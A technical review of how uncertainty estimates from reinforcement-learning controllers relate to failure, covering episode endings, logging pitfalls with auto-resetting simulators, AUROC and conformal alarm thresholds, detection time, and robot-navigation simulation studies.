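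Terminal states are missing from the critic's training data, but the critic has learned from states similar to the last one before a truncation. For example, a simulated runner in mid-stride at step 1,000 was probably in almost the same pose at step 700 and kept running.

The targets for such states conflict if the program treats time limits as terminations. A runner that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 has a long-run value of about 100. The same pose then has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 at step 700 and a target of 1 at step 1,000. Pardo and colleagues show that a critic without access to the clock learns an inaccurate average of such targets and cannot distinguish the timeouts from randomness in the environment. A critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns would include this apparent randomness in its aleatoric uncertainty. Critics trained on different samples of the data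 might also disagree more, but neither effect would be related to danger.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. The practice was less settled a few years ago. *Learning to Locomote* reported significant gains from it, especially for two simulated runners that often reach the time limit, and said that researchers often overlooked the choice or did not document it. In older studies, it may be impossible to tell which targets the critics learned from.

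A controller that receives the remaining time as an input is an exception. The time limit is part of its task, so the critic's target at the last step is the reward alone. When Pardo and colleagues trained such a controller to balance a pendulum, its critic learned to predict a smaller return as time ran out. The critic of a controller without this input learned to predict a constant return.

### Uncertainty about value can fall before a crash

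A critic's prediction covers everything that may still happen in the episode, so uncertainty about it does too. Near the end there is less left to be uncertain about. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, made this exact with a formula that links the uncertainty at one step to the uncertainty at the next. With discounting, it is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × expected u(s′, a′),

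and u is zero after termination. Here u is the value uncertainty, meaning the epistemic variance of the predicted return. The local uncertainty ν covers only what the data leave open about the immediate reward and the next state. The factor is γ² because multiplying a quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81.

Suppose the local uncertainty is 1 at every step, γ is 0.9, and the controller is heading for a certain crash. At the last decision there is no next step to add, so u = 1. One decision earlier, u = 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81, and earlier values follow in the same way.

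| Decisions left, including this one | Value uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The car has the same amount of information about each of these states, yet its value uncertainty falls by almost four-fifths as it approaches the wall. An alarm triggered by a rise in this uncertainty would not go off.

The final estimate could still stand out if the last state were much less familiar than the others. Let its local uncertainty be L, and keep 1 for all earlier steps. Working backwards, the final estimate is higher than all the earlier ones only if

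L > 1 / (1 − γ²).

That means L must exceed 5.26 for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99, which Pardo and colleagues used in many of their experiments. A crash state ten times as unfamiliar as the road before it would therefore produce a peak at the end with γ = 0.9 but not with γ = 0.99.

These sums assume that the controller's model already predicts the crash. The equation uses the expected uncertainty of the next step, so an unlikely event contributes little until it happens. For example, if the next state has a 1% chance of being a patch of ice with a value uncertainty of 50, and is otherwise an ordinary last step with an uncertainty of 1, the estimate before the ice is 1 + 0.81 × (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) = 2.21. If the car hits the ice, the estimate jumps to 50. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) includes a small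 example in which the variance is 15.7 at the start and 25.0 at a later state. Uncertainty therefore usually falls towards the end of an episode if nothing surprising happens, but it can also rise.

### Comparing endings of different kinds

The fall in value uncertainty also depends on how the episode ends. When an episode is truncated, the critic's estimate still includes rewards expected after the cut-off, so its uncertainty doesn't shrink as the cut-off approaches. With a local uncertainty of 1 at each step and γ = 0.9, it stays at 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26, whereas it falls to 1 at the last decision before a termination.

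This could badly distort a comparison of outcomes. In many robot tasks, success ends the episode at once, while failed attempts run until the time limit. Every failure would then have a final value uncertainty of 5.26 and every success a value of 1, even if the controller knew all the states equally well. The score would separate the two groups perfectly without measuring danger. For a simulated runner that either falls or survives until the time limit, the survivors would look uncertain instead. Researchers who use critics would need to compare terminations only with other terminations, or measure local uncertainty instead.

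Some safety methods produce a similar fall in the middle of an episode. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, a safety violation shrinks the discount factor for that step without stopping the simulation, and larger violations shrink it more. If a violation halves a discount factor of 0.9, future uncertainty has a weight of 0.45² ≈ 0.20 instead of 0.81. A value uncertainty of 5.26 would drop to about 2.07 at the step where the controller did something dangerous.

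How a method adds up uncertainty also affects how much its estimate falls over an episode. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that many exploration methods add standard deviations across steps, although only variances add up correctly. Suppose an episode has 100 independent steps, each with a variance of 0.01, and no discounting. At the start, the total variance is 1, so the true standard deviation is 1, but adding the 100 standard deviations of 0.1 gives 10. At the last step, both methods give 0.1. The incorrect sum therefore falls a hundredfold over the episode, while the true standard deviation falls tenfold.

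### What the equation assumes

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove their result for a finite number of states and a fixed policy. They assume that average rewards lie within known limits and that no state occurs twice in an episode. The second assumption excludes little, because adding the step number to the state makes every state in an episode unique. Their result gives an upper bound on the variance. Luis and colleagues derive an equation for the exact variance. In their small example, the exact variance is 15.7, while a tighter version of the earlier bound still gives 21.3. They also assume that what the controller learns about one state and action gives it no information about the others.

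The version by Luis and colleagues also multiplies the local term by γ², which scales every number in the table by 0.81 without changing the pattern. More importantly, their main result assumes that the rewards are known. If the rewards are known and the next step is certain to end the episode, there is nothing left to learn about the return, so the variance at the last decision is zero. This would apply to a car that is one metre from a wall and certain to hit it, if its programmer has specified the penalty for a crash.

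None of these assumptions holds neatly for a neural network. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning violates several of them, since states recur, the policy keeps changing and nobody can compute the local uncertainty exactly. They call their use of the equation in that setting a heuristic. Using it improved a standard game-playing algorithm on most of 57 Atari games. This is evidence that the estimates help a controller explore, but it is little evidence of whether they are accurate at the last step of an episode.

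Whether the disagreement of an ensemble of critics follows the equation depends on how the critics learn. Luis and colleagues let each critic bootstrap from its own predictions, so disagreement about later steps carries over to earlier ones. If all the critics share one target, most of that disagreement disappears, and the fall towards the end may disappear too. Disagreement about actions and novelty scores involve no prediction of future reward, so they have no built-in reason to fall.

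### What the training data contained

Local uncertainty depends on experience. For a problem with a finite list of states, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that under common statistical assumptions

ν ≤ C / n,

where n is the number of times the controller has tried the action in that state, and C is a constant that depends on the rewards and the number of possible next states. After four tries the bound is C/4, and after 10,000 it is C/10,000. The formula has no term for whether those tries went well. A controller that has hit a certain wall 10,000 times in a simulator should be about as certain at the wall as it is in a parking space it has used 10,000 times.

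For a controller trained only on successful demonstrations, n = 0 for every failure. If its uncertainty estimate rises in unfamiliar states, the estimate should be high whenever the controller fails. It should also be high during some successes, because harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, are unfamiliar too.

In an invented example, two controllers each fail in 20 of 100 episodes, and an ideal alarm goes off whenever a controller makes its last decision in an unfamiliar state.

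| Training | Alarms in 20 failures | Alarms in 80 successes | Share of alarms that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many crashes in a simulator | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Successful demonstrations only | 20 | 16 | 56% |

The two controllers differ only in how many of their failures were familiar. For the first, the alarm is useless because it goes off in a fifth of the failures and a fifth of the successes, so an episode with an alarm is no more likely to be a failure than any other. For the second, the alarm goes off in every failure, and more than half of the episodes with an alarm are failures.

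The contrast may be smaller in practice, because training also changes which failures are left. A controller learns to avoid the crashes it can prevent. The remaining failures include risks it can estimate well, such as a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, but also situations it never met in training. Most of its training crashes may also come from early attempts, in states that the finished controller rarely visits. So even if it crashed often in training, its next crash may still be unlike the earlier ones.

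Familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy on a wide variety of situations, using a simulator that could start it anywhere. Its critic in effect estimates how many steps the robot needs to get back to a safe region. That number is finite if the robot can recover and infinite once failure is unavoidable. But a neural network is a continuous function and can't jump to infinity. If the last recoverable states need 10, 12 and 14 steps, the network may well output 16 for a state from which the robot can't recover. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues warn that their critic can classify unsafe states as safe in this way, and they added a second measure based on the distance to failure. Several critics with the same smoothness could all output about 16,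 so their disagreement would be low even though the state is unsafe.

The demonstration-trained controller can miss failures for another reason. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that a network learns to represent details that matter for its task, such as the ball in the game Breakout, and to ignore changes that don't, such as a new background. They consider this an advantage for exploration. But if no cup ever slipped in the demonstrations, training did not require the network to represent the first millimetres of a slip, and feature collapse could keep the uncertainty low until the cup has visibly moved.

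An environment can start to behave differently while every state still looks familiar. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish this from states that the controller met too rarely in training. If somebody waxes the floor without changing how it looks, the robot's critics still agree, but the robot slides into the shelf. Prashant and colleagues argue that variance in predicted value misses such cases. Their detector instead learns which next states normally follow from a given state, and raises an alarm when the actual next state fits badly. It can therefore detect the slide only after the robot has started sliding.

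### Causes and consequences of a failure

High uncertainty at a failure doesn't show that uncertainty was high before it. Suppose a robot arm moves a cup across a table and makes ten decisions per second. Ten seconds into the episode, the cup slips out of the gripper 80 cm above the floor. It lands 0.4 seconds later. The episode has a 30-second limit, so the controller makes about 200 more decisions with the cup on the floor.

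If no training image contains a cup on the floor, the uncertainty estimate at the final step will be high. It will correctly mark the episode as a failure, but 20 seconds late. The state was unsafe by the time the cup left the gripper, and perhaps earlier, when the grip was already too loose to correct. The final uncertainty is high because the mistake changed the scene, and the controller may have been fully certain while making the mistake.

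The rule for ending an episode largely determines which of the two an experiment measures. If a sensor stops the run as soon as the cup slips, the last decision comes just before the visible damage, and a high estimate at that step is more interesting. If failed runs always continue to the time limit, the last estimate describes the aftermath. On a real robot, the recording may include a person reaching in to pick up the cup, which would be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the policy.

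As with the braking car, an estimate made just before the failure can be too late to prevent it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested their method on a drone and on a cart that balances a pole, because both have states from which failure is inevitable. Doing nothing leads to failure in these tasks, so no emergency stop is available.

An experimenter can look for the moment when failure became unavoidable by using a simulator that saves and restores its state. PyTorch's *IsaacLabWrapper* documentation describes how to do this with a scene in the robot simulator Isaac Lab. The experimenter could rewind a failed run to half a second before the slip and try many actions, then do the same from a tenth of a second before. If some actions save the cup from the first point and none do from the second, the state probably became unsafe in between, although the search could have missed an action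 that would have worked. A rise in uncertainty before that moment could be a warning, while a later rise can only detect a failure that is already certain.

### When the last observation belongs to the next episode

A recording error can also ruin a measurement at the last step. Researchers often run many copies of a simulation at once, and the copies finish at different times. To avoid waiting, the software restarts each copy as soon as its episode ends. Depending on how it does this, the observation that arrives with the end signal may already come from the next episode.

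*Vectorized Environments*, a guide to the widely used training library Stable-Baselines3, states that when an episode ends, the returned observation is the first one of the next episode, and the real last observation is in a separate field. For the car, the record would show a crash signal next to a picture of an undamaged car at the starting line.

Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, lists three ways in which Gymnasium can handle a restart.

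| Reset mode | Observation that arrives with the end signal | Where to find the true last observation |
|---|---|---|
| Same-step | First of the next episode | In the field `final_obs` |
| Next-step | Last of the finished episode | Returned directly |
| Disabled | Last of the finished episode | Returned directly |

Older Gymnasium versions used same-step mode, with a different name for the field, but next-step is now the default. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* fixes the mode to same-step for that robot simulator. Sometimes the last observation is missing altogether. According to PyTorch, versions of Gym before 0.22 didn't return it, and one setting of the Isaac Lab link replaces it with "not a number" markers. Those markers are easier to spot than an observation from the start of the next episode, which looks like valid data.

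This error would probably hide a real signal. Every episode begins near the starting line, so the states there are among the most familiar to the controller. If the true estimates were 0.9 before crashes and 0.2 before successes, and the estimate at the starting line is 0.1, the faulty record would contain 0.1 for both. A researcher would conclude that final uncertainty is unrelated to failure.

The same error has the opposite effect on a detector that compares consecutive states, like the one by Prashant and colleagues. A car that is one metre from a wall in one state and at a standstill 60 metres away in the next has made an impossible move. The detector would raise an alarm at the end of every episode, including the successful ones.

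In next-step mode, the program passes the true last observation to the controller, which computes an action and perhaps an uncertainty, but the simulator ignores the action and restarts. The log then contains an extra estimate from the terminal state, where a critic's output is extrapolation. According to *The Value of Autoresetting*, a guide to these modes, programmers must exclude this false step from training. Otherwise the critic learns from terminal states, but from data that treats the start of the next episode as the result of the last action, such as a crashed car moving to the starting line.

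The simplest protection is to save the uncertainty when the controller picks its action, before the simulator moves. The last value saved before the end signal is then the final-step estimate in every mode. Researchers who need the terminal observation have to recover it from the right field and process it like every other observation. Towers notes that in Gymnasium 1.1 several tools that rescale observations don't support same-step mode, because they would not rescale the stored last observation. A network trained on speeds scaled to between −1 and 1 would then receive a raw speed of 10, and its uncertainty could rise sharply at the end of a normal drive.

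## Turning estimates into alarms and measuring their accuracy

A controller that makes 200 decisions in an episode produces 200 uncertainty estimates, but the episode has only one outcome. To test whether uncertainty correlates with failure, researchers first have to reduce each episode's estimates to a single score, and the method they choose can determine the result.

### From a series to one score

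Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried six scores in *Last Step Matters*, a study of software agents that search the web: the last estimate, the means of the last three, the last five and the whole series, the highest value, and the lowest. The table applies four of them to two invented episodes of ten decisions. In one, uncertainty spikes in the middle (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). In the other, it rises at the end (0.1 six times, then 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8).

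| Score | Spike in the middle | Rise at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the last three | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean over the episode | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both episodes have the same mean, but the one that ended calmly has the higher maximum. A study that reports maxima therefore tests whether uncertainty was high at some point, not whether it was high at the end. Lee and Har, for example, score each episode by its highest five-decision average.

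An alarm that has to work during the episode can only use the estimates so far. It can compute their maximum, their mean and the mean of the last few at every step. It can also use the current estimate, but usually can't identify it as the final one until the episode is over. The exceptions are when the time limit is available to the controller or the controller ends the episode itself, as a software agent does when it submits an answer. The mean of all estimates so far responds less to each new one as the episode goes on. After 200 decisions, one estimate of 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises it by only 0.004.

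Averaging the estimates over a short window filters out brief spikes. When *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared windows with alarms based on single steps, the single-step alarms went off in most successful episodes and were only slightly faster. But a window can miss a rise at the end of an episode. With a five-decision window and a threshold of 0.5, a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 sets off the alarm only at the third high estimate. If the car hits the wall after the second, the alarm never goes off, although the final estimate was 0.9.

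### How episode length misleads

Suppose each safe step has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 9.5% in a 100-step episode (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 39% in a 500-step episode (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Real estimates at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the chance probably grows more slowly, but a longer episode still has more steps at which a high value can occur.

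Scoring each episode by its highest estimate can inflate the AUROC when failed episodes run until a timeout, because they contain more estimates than successful ones. Suppose successes take 100 steps, failures run to a limit of 500, and every estimate is random noise from the same distribution. In a pair with one success and one failure, the highest of the 600 estimates is equally likely to occur at any step, so it falls in the failed episode with probability 500/600. The maximum would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83, even though the estimates contain no information about the controller.

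Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found an extreme case of this in robot policies that follow written instructions. Successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that practically every failure was longer than every success. Scores that add up uncertainty over the whole episode have the same weakness. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* found that such sums did much better on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, and concluded that the sums detect failures mainly by their length.

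One remedy is to score only a fixed number of steps from the start of each episode. Another is to pick a step and compare only the episodes still running at that point. Both are useful for testing early warnings, but they don't help much with the last step, because the first usually discards it and the second would compare a success on its final step with a failure that still has many steps to go. If all failures are longer than all successes, no success ends at the same step as a failure, so the effect of the outcome can't be separated from the effect of time.

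Each episode has only one final-step estimate, so longer episodes don't have more chances to produce a high score. But the estimate can still depend on episode length. If uncertainty rises over time in every episode, failures that end at step 500 will have higher final estimates than successes that end at step 100. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes two checks for this. Researchers can replace each score with its step number and recompute the AUROC, which shows how well elapsed time alone separates failures from successes. They can also compare only attempts at the same task that have reached the same step, which removes differences in both elapsed time and task difficulty.

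Some studies instead measure progress as a percentage of the episode's length, as Li, Yu and colleagues do at intervals of 10%. This lines up the endings, but it only works after the episode has ended, because its length isn't known until then. With the lengths above, the halfway point is step 50 in a success and step 250 in a timeout.

### AUROC by hand

Once every episode has a score, AUROC measures how well the scores separate failures from successes. It is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. Suppose three failed episodes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three successful ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives nine pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9 ≈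 0.89.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare methods whose scores have different units. It can also be fragile in small samples. Lee and Har's main test on a real robot has 20 failures and 30 successes, which make 600 pairs of one failure and one success. If one failed episode moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 30 pairs would change and the AUROC would fall by 0.05.

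An AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a detector impractical if it raises false alarms in more than 40% of successful episodes, so their main measure ignores thresholds that exceed that rate. An engineer also has to choose a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't help with that. In one of Lee and Har's simulated tests, an entropy score had an AUROC of 0.85, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) was only 0.54, and an alarm that never went off would get 0.50. The score ranked the episodes well, but its threshold came from other conditions and didn't suit this test.

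### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold comes from past successes. The engineer records n successful episodes that played no part in training the detector, takes the highest score from each, and sorts these maxima. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Lee and Har used 50 successes per test suite and a target of 5%. Since 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, which is the second highest.

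This works because the maximum of a new successful episode of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51 ≈ 3.9%. With the 48th smallest as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51 ≈ 5.9%, which is above the target.

Because the calculation uses the maximum, the 5% applies to the whole episode, however many decisions it contains, which isn't true when a threshold is set separately for each step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested both approaches with its combined detector. The step-by-step thresholds caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful episodes, while a single conformal threshold caught 59% and raised false alarms in 13%.

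The same formula works for final-step estimates if the engineer sorts the last estimates of the 50 successes instead of their maxima. This threshold is valid only for judging an episode after it ends. Using it at every step could set off constant alarms, because a robot may be much less certain while it grasps a cup than once the cup is in the box.

A conformal threshold can also vary over time to allow for such normal ups and downs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build a band from the average score of past successes at each step plus a margin. They choose the margin so that a new success stays inside the band for the whole episode with the desired probability. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because changed conditions can slow the robot down, and step 40 may then fall at a different stage of the task. A varying band also lacks data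 late in episodes that time out. If every past success finished by step 100, the engineer has to extend the band to step 500 by some arbitrary rule.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers new successful episodes of the same kind as the recorded ones. It holds on average over all the sets of 50 episodes the engineer might have recorded, but not for every set. In about 28% of sets, at most one of the 50 recorded maxima is in the top 5% for all successes, and the true false-alarm rate is then above 5%.

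Small samples can make it impossible to set a threshold for a low target. A 5% target requires at least 19 successes, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successes for each of their real-robot thresholds, so the lowest target they could set was about 7%.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm that never goes off would meet any false-alarm target and miss every failure. To guarantee limits on both kinds of error, Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter procedure that also needs recorded failures, between 92 and 120 for each threshold. It returns no threshold if the data can't support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for false-alarm targets from 15 to 50%. When it did return one, both targets were always met on familiar tasks, but the targets were modest. With false alarms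 limited to 20%, the highest detection rate it could certify in at least half of the runs was 35% of failures caught in time.

Changed conditions are a bigger practical problem, because the detector is most useful when something unexpected happens. In the same experiments, an ordinary conformal threshold with a 20% target triggered alarms in 19% of successes on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. Xu and colleagues had a real robot fold a towel that started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, and wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. Thresholds set under normal conditions often flagged most of these episodes, including successes. Xu and colleagues note that even the successful runs were often slow and jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. The normal thresholds still worked well in their simulations, where the camera moved up by 10 cm during the episode.

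### When failures are rare

If failures are rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, and the alarm goes off in 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It then goes off in 40 failures and 95 successes, so about 70% of its alarms are false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Successful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
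| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or 30%. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms instead of 95, and 81% of alarms would be right. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which is Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of episodes that fail, T the share of failures that the alarm catches and F the share of successes in which it goes off.

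AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on π, so they don't show this problem. The alarm in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 whether 5% or 50% of episodes fail. Test sets often contain a far higher share of failures than normal operation would, because researchers need enough failures to measure accuracy. In the largest dataset of Podolinsky and colleagues, 1,258 of 2,180 episodes failed. At that failure rate, 92% of the warnings from the alarm in the table would be correct.

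An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be useful. The episodes it flags fail six times as often as average, and only 1.2% of the others fail. Catching 40 failures may justify 95 false alarms if each alarm only makes a robot pause for a second, but probably not if each one calls an engineer out at night.

### Detection time

The detection time is the first moment at which the score crosses the threshold. Xu and colleagues measure it from the start of the episode and compare it with the average duration of a successful episode. This comparison is useful because a detector that goes off only after most successful episodes would have ended is hardly better than a fixed time limit. Lee and Har instead express detection time as a percentage of the episode's length, from 0 at the start to 100 at the end.

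An average detection time usually includes only the failures that the alarm caught. If ten episodes fail, one detector might catch two of them, both 20% of the way through the episode. Another might catch the same two at 20% and the other eight at 60%. The second detector is better, but its average detection time is later, at 52% compared with 20% for the first.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proposes a measure that combines accuracy and speed. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a failure caught at a fraction d of the maximum episode length counts as 1 − d instead of 1. If all failures run to the time limit, an alarm that goes off at the last step of every failure and never in a success has a balanced accuracy of 1.0, but it scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 on the combined measure, the same as an alarm that never goes off. The combined measure suits someone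 who wants to prevent failures, while balanced accuracy suits someone who wants to sort recordings afterwards.

Neither of them shows whether an alarm came before the failure. In the 30-second episode with the dropped cup, the cup slipped at ten seconds. An alarm at 15 seconds would come after the slip, but its detection time would be 50%, which sounds reasonably early. To tell a prediction from a late detection, someone has to mark when each failure began. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* deliberately labels only whole episodes, which saves work but doesn't show whether an alarm predicted a failure or detected it late.

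Podolinsky and colleagues marked the start of each failure by using a language model to find the first visible mistake in the episode or, if there was none, the moment when a human operator would have taken over. They then measured the share of failures in which the first alarm came by that point. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a fixed rule instead. The failure begins when the robot loses its grip on the object for the last time, or when nine in ten successful attempts would already have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first.

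Results can depend on which moment is marked as the start of a failure. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every marked time one second later, their detector lost its narrow lead on the real robot to one that tends to raise alarms later. If a robot made no mistake but was too slow, they marked the end of the episode as the start of the failure, so even an alarm at the last step counted as in time. A state can also become unsafe before a mistake is visible, so an alarm that counts as early may still be too late to help.

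## Simulation experiments: navigation, landing and driving

In a simulator, researchers can crash a controller thousands of times without breaking anything and choose exactly how the test world differs from the training world. In most simulation studies of uncertainty, they train a controller in one simulated world, stop its training, and change the world, for example by adding pedestrians, making the sensors noisier or moving the landing pad. They then check whether the uncertainty estimate rises.

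This design tests whether the estimate responds to unfamiliar states. It can also appear to test whether uncertainty is related to failure itself, because controllers fail more often in changed worlds. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 episodes in its training world and in 60 of 100 in a changed one. Its uncertainty is always 0.1 in the training world and 0.4 in the changed one, whatever the outcome. The AUROC for failure is 0.77 across all 200 episodes, but 0.5 within either world, because failures and successes there have identical scores. To find out whether uncertainty is related to failure, researchers have to compare failures with successes in the same world.

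Simulation experiments have to measure uncertainty at the right time. Most average it over whole episodes, and only a few look at the steps just before a crash.

### A robot among pedestrians

Flögel and colleagues came closest to comparing final-step estimates by outcome. They first published their experiments in 2024 and revised them in July 2025. Their robot learned to swap places with one person, who started at a random point on a circle of radius 7 m. They then added noise to the robot's observations, added noise to its actions, made people walk up to eight times as fast, and added more people. The action noise turned the robot by a random extra angle and slowed it by a random factor, to imitate poor grip.

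Dropout and the ensemble each produced 20 outputs per decision. Flögel and colleagues averaged the estimates over the last four steps to smooth out brief jumps. They took this average one step before the impact in episodes with a collision, and when the robot was closest to a person in episodes without one.

This is better than comparing the last steps of the two kinds of episode. A successful episode ends with the robot at its goal, possibly with nobody near it, so its last step would differ from a collision in many ways unrelated to danger. They also compared collisions rather than failures in general, which helps because many failures in these simulations are timeouts. In one of their tests, a standard policy trained on a more orderly crossing met pedestrians in random positions. It timed out in 33% of episodes and collided in 8%.

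Under action and velocity noise, uncertainty estimated with dropout was higher before collisions than at the closest approach in safe episodes. The ensemble's estimates showed no such difference and responded less to the changes overall.

The dropout signal came from the network's features, which it computes from its observations, rather than from its actions. In an example episode, feature uncertainty rose as the robot approached a person while action uncertainty stayed low, because the 20 passes produced different features but nearly the same command. An alarm based only on action uncertainty could therefore have missed the approach. Flögel and colleagues conclude that feature uncertainty can reveal risky situations even when the robot is certain about its action, and they warn that the policy can be overconfident in changed environments.

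The difference in feature uncertainty between collisions and safe episodes may partly reflect distance. Feature uncertainty rises whenever the robot gets close to someone, and the gap is almost zero just before a collision, while the closest approach in a safe episode might be a metre. If distance explains the whole difference, a range sensor would provide the same warning more directly. Comparing collisions with near misses at the same distance would show how much of the difference distance doesn't explain. The samples were also uneven, because collisions were less common when the changes were mild, which left fewer to average.

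The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" were not very reliable either. Observation noise is a standard source of aleatoric uncertainty, but as it increased, dropout's epistemic estimate for the robot's heading grew 3.5 times as fast as its aleatoric estimate. Flögel and colleagues point out that the robot's training was so simple that all the changed worlds were partly unfamiliar to it. Noise therefore produced observations that the robot had never encountered in training, and both kinds of uncertainty rose.

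### When the robot acted on the estimate

Flögel and colleagues then used the estimate to trigger a change of controller. The robot switched to ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) when either the feature uncertainty or the epistemic uncertainty about the heading exceeded its threshold, but only if a person was nearby and the robot was not already moving away. ORCA calculates evasive movements from the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. For extra caution, the robot treated each person as 1.5 times as large as observed. Flögel and colleagues decided against simply slowing the robot down, because that isn't always safe when people move fast.

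The table gives the growth in feature uncertainty as the change became stronger, together with the share of collisions that the switch prevented.

| Change to the world | Growth in uncertainty, dropout | Growth in uncertainty, ensemble | Collisions prevented, dropout | Collisions prevented, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 1.84 | 0.11 | 100% | 79% |
| Action noise | 0.87 | 0.03 | 6% | 0% |
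| Faster people | 0.20 | 0 | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 0.65 | 0.38 | 81% | 59% |

Each growth figure is the increase in uncertainty per unit of change, as a fraction of the uncertainty in the unchanged world. Observation noise ranged from 0 to 2, so at the strongest noise the dropout estimate was 1 + 1.84 × 2 ≈ 4.7 times its normal value, and the ensemble's was about 1.2 times. The growth figures are only comparable within a row, because the rows use different units, such as noise strength and number of people.

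Under action noise, the dropout estimate was higher before collisions, but acting on it prevented only 6% of them, with a spread of 5 percentage points. This is probably because ORCA's commands were subject to the same noise as the policy's. ORCA might choose a heading that avoided the person, but the noise could turn the robot elsewhere, so the robot could not reliably respond even if the warning was correct. At the strongest setting, the noise in the heading had a standard deviation of 2, which is about 115 degrees if the unit is radians.

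An alarm can also come too late for the backup controller to help. People who walk four times as fast cover the last metre in a quarter of the time, which may be why switching to the backup controller prevented only 56% of collisions with them. Observation noise is easier to deal with because the robot still moves as commanded, so a controller that stays well away from people can make up for a policy's bad choices.

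However, preventing every collision under observation noise doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate distinguished dangerous encounters from safe ones. Flögel and colleagues report higher uncertainty before collisions only for action and velocity noise. If observation noise kept the uncertainty above its threshold nearly all the time, the robot would have switched to ORCA whenever somebody came near, and a robot programmed to do that might have done just as well without any uncertainty estimate. The percentages compare switching only with never switching, and don't show how often the robot switched unnecessarily.

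Flögel and colleagues also trained a network to predict collisions from the uncertainty estimates and how they changed over time. It performed well only under action noise, and they dropped it because they could not claim that it would generalise. This fits their comparison of collisions with safe encounters, where the estimates seemed to contain information about an approaching collision under action noise. However, these were the collisions the robot was least able to avoid. For the final system, they set the thresholds by hand after studying how the estimates responded to the changes. They acknowledge that this is a drawback, because an engineer would need to know in advance what might go wrong.

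### Earlier evidence against dropout

Ensembles had done better in older experiments. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on a grid of 12 by 4 squares with a wall across the middle. The controller started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 at the goal. The test mirrored this task, with the start on the right and the goal on the left.

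The uncertainty measured was about the value of the chosen action, meaning its predicted return, and was averaged over each episode. The ensemble had 10 outputs, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Its uncertainty fell in the original world during training and was always higher in the mirrored one. Dropout was much less consistent, and its uncertainty sometimes rose during training. It was at times higher in the mirrored world, especially early on, but the order later reversed. A user relying on the dropout estimate at that point would have mistaken the unfamiliar world for the familiar one.

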